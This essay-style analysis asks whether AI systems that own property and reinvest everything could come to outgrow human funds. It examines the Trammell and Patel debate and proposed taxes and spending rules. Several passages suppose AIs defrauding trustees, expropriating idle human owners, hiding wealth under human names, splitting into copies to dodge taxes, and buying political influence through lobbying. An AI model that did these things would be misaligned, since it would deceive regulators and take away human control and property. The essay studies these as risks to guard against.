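Suppose people start with 99 times as much wealth as the AI, and both sides earn the same return and take the same investment risk. People spend 3% a year and their funds have a 1% yearly loss risk, while the AI spends nothing and loses nothing. The gap is 4 percentage points a year, so the two sides reach parity in about 115 years. After another 115 years, the AI has a 99-to-1 lead. If people instead spend 0.5% a year and the loss risk is 0.1%, the gap is 0.6 points and parity takes about 766 years.

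| Human funds compared with the AI | Payout | Return | Investment risk | Loss risk | Gap | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payout, some losses | 3% | 0 | 0 | 1% | 4% | 115 |
| Very patient and very safe | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 766 |
| Lower returns, cautious investing, losses as in Bursa | 3% | 1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.8% | 68 |
| Ordinary payout, but the AI has a 3% loss risk | 3% | 0 | 0 | −2% | 1% | 460 |

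An AI owner can lose its wealth too, as in the last row. A court could freeze its accounts, or its developer could shut it down. Early on, its yearly risk of losing its wealth might well be higher than a university's.

A bigger head start helps less than one might expect. If humans began with 999 units of wealth for every one the AI had, the time in the first row would rise from 115 years to 173. Halving the gap in growth rates would instead double the 115 years to 230.

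The calculation assumes that all rates stay constant for centuries and that nobody adds new money to the human funds. It also treats the risk of loss as an average over many funds that fail independently, since any single fund either survives or doesn't. It ignores physical limits, although 766 years of growth at 5% would multiply the AI's wealth by more than 10^16.

The first row assumes that the 1% human funds lose each year disappears, which is the assumption most likely to overstate how well those funds would keep pace. If the AI ended up with that money, by buying the assets cheaply or by defrauding the trustees, parity would come after about 39 years.

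### Why accumulation used to correct itself

People have always differed in patience, yet no family has ended up owning everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that this could change. Piketty had argued that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but that wealth probably will concentrate this way in the future.

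In their account of the past, capital is of little use without workers, just as a hammer is of little use without someone to swing it. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital earning 6%, so its owners receive 6 units a year. If they double their capital while the number of workers stays the same, much of the new equipment stands idle, and the return might fall to 2.5%. The owners would then receive only 5 units a year, so the rich can reduce their combined income by all saving more. Meanwhile, wages rise because each worker has more equipment to work with.

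Rognlie's *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (2014) made much the same objection soon after Piketty's book appeared. Trammell and Patel also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. In the conversation *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Trammell and the economist Alex Imas marvel that wages still make up over 60% of income after all the automation since the Industrial Revolution.

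Under full automation, a robot can swing the hammer, so the second 100 units of capital earn nearly as much as the first. The owners of 200 units then receive close to 12 a year, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel later clarified that full automation means nobody's labour would be necessary to make the things people value, though people might still work and even earn high wages.

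Income would then be about as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

If everybody then saved the same fraction and earned the same return, inequality would be extreme but would stop growing. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep growing because some people will go on saving more than others, and the capital they accumulate will no longer push returns down. They add that a family that squandered its fortune could almost never recover, because its members would have no useful labour to sell.

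### Who would end up with the wealth

Trammell and Patel conclude that the world will belong to those who start out richest, save the most, bind themselves and their heirs most firmly to saving, and invest in the most "Kelly-like" way. "Kelly-like" refers to a formula for how much risk to take.

Trammell and Patel have human owners in mind. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to them, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it funny that they name charitable trusts as a growing source of capital but leave out AIs. An AI that could own property would do well by every standard on their list except starting wealth. It could reinvest everything, and Trammell and Patel note that AIs may find it easier than people to commit to a policy. Humans would start with more wealth, but even a 99-to-1 lead disappears in about a century if AI-owned wealth grows 4 percentage points a year faster.

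The essay's forecast for perpetual funds is fairly favorable. The authors expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and expect foundations that spend slowly to receive a growing share of income. They say the American rule that foundations distribute 5% a year will become "close to meaningless", because returns in an automated economy will probably be many times higher than that.

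This is true if the foundation's rivals spend much of what they earn. A foundation that earns 50% and pays out 5% reinvests 90% of its return, which few households would match. But its wealth would shrink by about 5% a year relative to that of an AI that spent nothing, so a 99-to-1 lead would last only 92 years.

High returns would help much more if people spent a fixed sum each year. At a return of 50%, a fund of 100 units paying out 3 units a year would lose only about 6% of its relative size in total, though the payout would seem far smaller to each new generation of beneficiaries as the fund grew.

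### The Kelly rule

The Kelly rule, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, is a formula for how much an investor should risk to grow wealth as fast as possible over a long run of bets. If a coin comes up heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker pays even money, betting everything on heads gives the highest expected gain, 20% per toss, but the first tail leaves the gambler with nothing. For an even-money bet, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 60% − 40%, or 20% of current wealth on each toss.

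Suppose 100 tosses produce 60 heads. A gambler who starts with 100 units and stakes 20% each time ends with about 750. One who stakes 10% ends with 450. One who stakes 40% ends with 78, even though the odds favoured them, because the losses come out of larger sums than the gains do.

Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who invest roughly according to the Kelly criterion eventually own nearly everything, with probability approaching one. More cautious investors grow their wealth too slowly, and more daring ones ruin themselves. Trammell and Patel therefore advise people who are not yet rich to take unusual risks, while warning that most will go bust. A fund whose beneficiaries depend on its income could hardly take that advice.

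To divide wealth between shares and safe bonds, the Kelly investor puts a fraction into shares equal to their expected extra return over bonds divided by the square of their volatility. If shares earn 5 percentage points more than bonds, with volatility of 18%, that fraction is about 154%, so the investor borrows to buy more shares. A fund with 70% in shares, like Norway's, would grow about 1.2% a year more slowly than the Kelly investor's wealth, before any spending (third row of the table).

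But the formula depends on the expected return, which nobody knows. If shares earned only 2.5 percentage points more than bonds, the borrower's wealth would grow no faster than that of someone who held only bonds. The cautious fund would grow about one percentage point a year faster than either. An AI would gain from bold investing only if its forecast was good or it was lucky. Human trustees can reduce the disadvantage by holding more shares, but their beneficiaries would then have to accept deeper cuts after a crash.

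### Large funds, private companies and AI advice

Piketty found that American university endowments that started larger tended to earn higher rates of return between 1980 and 2010. He attributed this to economies of scale, since large funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. If properly investigating a private company costs $1 million, that is 1% of a $100 million fund but 0.0001% of a $1 trillion fund.

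The advantage may be growing. Much economic growth comes from young companies that expand quickly by taking customers from established ones, and most of them are private while they do so. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Outsiders struggle to value a company whose main asset is secret technology, so such a company often gets a better price from a few large investors who can examine it. If a few owners had most of the wealth, companies would have little reason to sell shares to anyone else.

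This could favour either side. In the 99-to-1 example, humans own 99% of the wealth but would probably divide it among billions of small holdings, while a single AI might own the remaining 1%. One percent of the world's financial assets in 2008 was already $1.9 trillion, close to the size of Norway's fund today. Humans would have to pool their money to benefit from their greater combined wealth, which is one of the better arguments for large public funds.

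Equal access to AI advice would close part of the gap. Trammell and Patel expect investing genius to stop mattering eventually, because everyone with a given budget will get the best advice that budget can buy. But budgets will differ, and good advice is of limited use to investors whom private companies turn away. AI might also make it cheaper to value secretive companies or to combine small savings. Trammell and Patel doubt this would remove the gap entirely, and they see no prospect of small investors earning more than large ones.

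Beren Millidge is more pessimistic in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. He compares humans to the landed aristocracy, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. They lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. The growth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to newcomers who started with little and reinvested their profits. He argues that an index fund has the same weakness as the aristocrats' wealth, because it mostly holds established companies.

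Millidge claims that if even 1% of new value leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share must shrink. That is correct, but the speed depends heavily on the size of the leak. If 1% of the gains on the original owners' capital goes to newcomers each time total wealth doubles, the owners' share takes about 138 doublings to halve. If half of those gains go to newcomers, which is closer to what Millidge thinks happened historically, the owners' share falls to 42% after three doublings.

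One reader replied that many heirs of European nobles are still rich. Another made the more important point that if AI is aligned, humans will have AI founders and managers working for them, as if a matching share of the new industrialists had worked to enrich the aristocrats. New value then goes to AIs only if they are free to keep what they earn.

### Do returns have to stay high for ever?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income considerably but doubts that the share would reach 100%. Unless machines can perfectly replace people at every task, capital would have to grow without limit for that to happen, and people keep adding to capital only while it earns enough to replace what wears out and to reward them for waiting.

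Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3–5% a year. Depreciation could be much larger, because the progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers also makes last year's chips obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a machine always has to produce 33% of its cost annually, however many machines already exist. Accumulation stops once the return on one more machine falls below that level. Capital's share of income might settle at 70% or 80%, with workers earning the rest.

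Trammell and Patel concede part of this in their essay. They write in a footnote that the net return on capital will fall to zero unless capital can grow exponentially on its own, after depreciation. In a note added that January, Trammell wrote that the continual arrival of new kinds of goods might slow or even block the process, though he thought it unlikely to do so permanently. Mowshowitz replied to Albrecht that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it has already done so. This assumes the point in dispute, since Albrecht is asking how the economy would reach that state.

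Even if the objection is right and total capital stops growing, ownership can still shift away from human funds. In Becker's model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital even though the return falls. An AI that required a lower return than people do would likewise keep saving after they had stopped, and would buy the capital they sold.

Albrecht's scenario does help human funds in another way, because if people still earn a fifth or more of all income as wages, they can keep adding to their funds, as donors add to university endowments. The four-part test leaves out such contributions.

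### Whether ownership itself would hold

All of this assumes that a human fund would still own its shares once AIs did the work. Many critics of Trammell and Patel think this assumption is the weakest part of their essay. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Patel later wrote in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on present laws, contracts and property rights surviving, and that AIs therefore need a reason to support them.

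Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property of their own would have reason to leave human property alone, even if humans produced nothing. He compares them to the other 49 American states, which don't seize Alaska's wealth of about $1 trillion, even though they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. If they did seize it, everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. Production collapsed when the Bolsheviks tried to abolish most private property after 1917.

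In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) challenged Assadi on that last step. Filan argued that Alaskans are useful to other Americans and could fight back, but AIs might distinguish owners who produce something from those who don't, take everything from the second group, and still feel quite safe.

Assadi replied that the line would move. Suppose there are three generations of AI, each more capable than the last. The oldest still does some useful work, but one day it will be obsolete and become an idle owner like the humans, so it would be foolish to help establish a rule that others may rob idle owners. Assadi also asked why, if constant upgrades kept AIs from ever becoming obsolete, humans couldn't upgrade themselves too. Filan doubted that humans could do so as easily, since engineers can inspect and modify an AI far more readily than a brain.

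Assadi acknowledges three exceptions. A single AI that quickly outgrew everyone else wouldn't need anyone's trust, and he puts the chance of runaway progress that might produce one at 5–10%. AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property rights at all. AIs might also agree to respect only each other's property, but he thinks this is unlikely because "AIs against humans" is one of many ways to divide the world, and most such divisions never lead to a war of extermination.

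Mowshowitz expects that third outcome if humans don't lose their wealth quickly enough by other means. He says history has many cases in which a group with little power held a lot of wealth and others took it while respecting one another's property. Assadi discusses America's treatment of the Cherokee, which is an awkward example for his argument. He says breaking treaties with them was irrational because it made other tribes unwilling to negotiate. But settlers' own property remained secure afterwards, so taking one group's land did not bring down the whole property system.

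Filan also worried that if one AI started some expropriation, others would have less reason to hold back. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of starting. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one starts is 39%. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another.

A partial loss seems more likely than a total one, and Assadi's argument gives less reason to rule it out. Governments already tax wealth without destroying confidence in property. If AIs controlled a legislature, they could lawfully pass a 2% yearly wealth tax on owners who do no work. In the four-part test, that would widen a 4% gap to 6% and shorten the time to parity from 115 years to 77.

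Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue on somewhat different grounds that letting AIs own property and make contracts would encourage peace, because both sides would gain from trade. They call these rights "not a panacea". A major drawback for human funds is that the rights create the patient AI owners they would have to compete with. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, because they will earn higher wages and invest them. He cares mainly about preventing violence and would be satisfied if humans securely owned 1%, but a founder who wanted to preserve human influence would not.

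### Slowing the patient owner down

Human funds could also keep their share if AI owners' wealth grew more slowly. Christiano suggested taxing savers. Suppose everyone earns 5%, the AI reinvests all of it, and human funds pay out 3% and reinvest 2%. A 50% tax on reinvested returns would cut the AI's growth to 2.5% and the funds' growth to 1%. The gap would shrink from 3 percentage points to 1.5, but the AI would still overtake the funds eventually.

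The result changes if the government puts the tax revenue into human funds, because they would get back what they had paid and also receive the AI's payments. The AI's share of wealth would then level off at about 17%, or 38% if the funds also had a 1% yearly risk of loss. How the government uses the revenue therefore matters at least as much as the tax rate. If it spent the revenue on current services, it would be taxing patient human funds without giving them anything in return.

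A state could collect such a tax as long as people controlled the state and could see who owned what. Exempting human-owned funds would be simpler than taxing and refunding them, but it would give AI owners a reason to hide their wealth under human names. A trust with one human beneficiary who receives a token sum each year might qualify for the exemption.

Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital itself, which takes a larger percentage from larger fortunes. They think it would need nearly worldwide agreement, because automation makes capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year.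 Robot factories wouldn't need a skilled local population, and some might operate at sea or in space. The country that attracted the most capital might also grow too powerful for the others to punish.

Mowshowitz thinks the great powers could enforce such a tax on Earth if they wanted to. He doubts that voters would still control those powers once people had no economic or military value. So the tax would have to start early, before it seemed necessary.

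Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would fail, because people can avoid it by saving less. Firms would then have less equipment, and wages would fall. This is a serious problem while most savers are human and most income comes from wages. The objection applies less to an AI that wants only to accumulate wealth, which would keep reinvesting as long as the tax left it any return. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth but think it is worth having anyway.

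A progressive tax would also fall heavily on some human funds. Norway's fund is one of the largest pools of wealth in the world, but it belongs to fewer than 6 million people and comes to roughly $360,000 each. Governments could set the rate by wealth per beneficiary, much as Congress now taxes university endowments by assets per student. An AI might respond by dividing its wealth among thousands of copies of itself, each below the threshold, so the law would have to count related AIs as one owner.

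Two gentler taxes would mostly fail to reach patient AI owners. A flat consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, as Trammell and Patel point out in a later note, but an AI that never consumes would never pay it. An inheritance tax wouldn't apply to an owner that never dies.

Their last proposal is to make individuals spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. If AI owners had to spend 3%, human funds that paid out 3% would not fall behind on the first part of the test. With a 1% loss risk, the human funds' lead would last about 460 years instead of 115. A human fund could not pay out less than the minimum unless the law exempted it.

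The main difficulty is deciding what counts as spending. Trammell and Patel expect some owners to "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. Mowshowitz expects enormous waste, with owners destroying resources just to comply. Worse, an AI with political aims might spend the required 3% on lobbying and persuasion. Its share of wealth would grow more slowly, but its influence would grow faster, defeating the rule's purpose. Regulators would need to exclude such spending and audit the rest, probably with AI systems of their own.

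Trammell and Patel also mention a maximum spending rate, to stop people from using up the assets that they and their heirs will depend on. Unlike the taxes and the spending minimum, it requires power only over human beneficiaries, not over AI owners. American law currently does nearly the opposite by setting a minimum payout for private foundations but none for companies that reinvest everything, whether humans or AIs run them.
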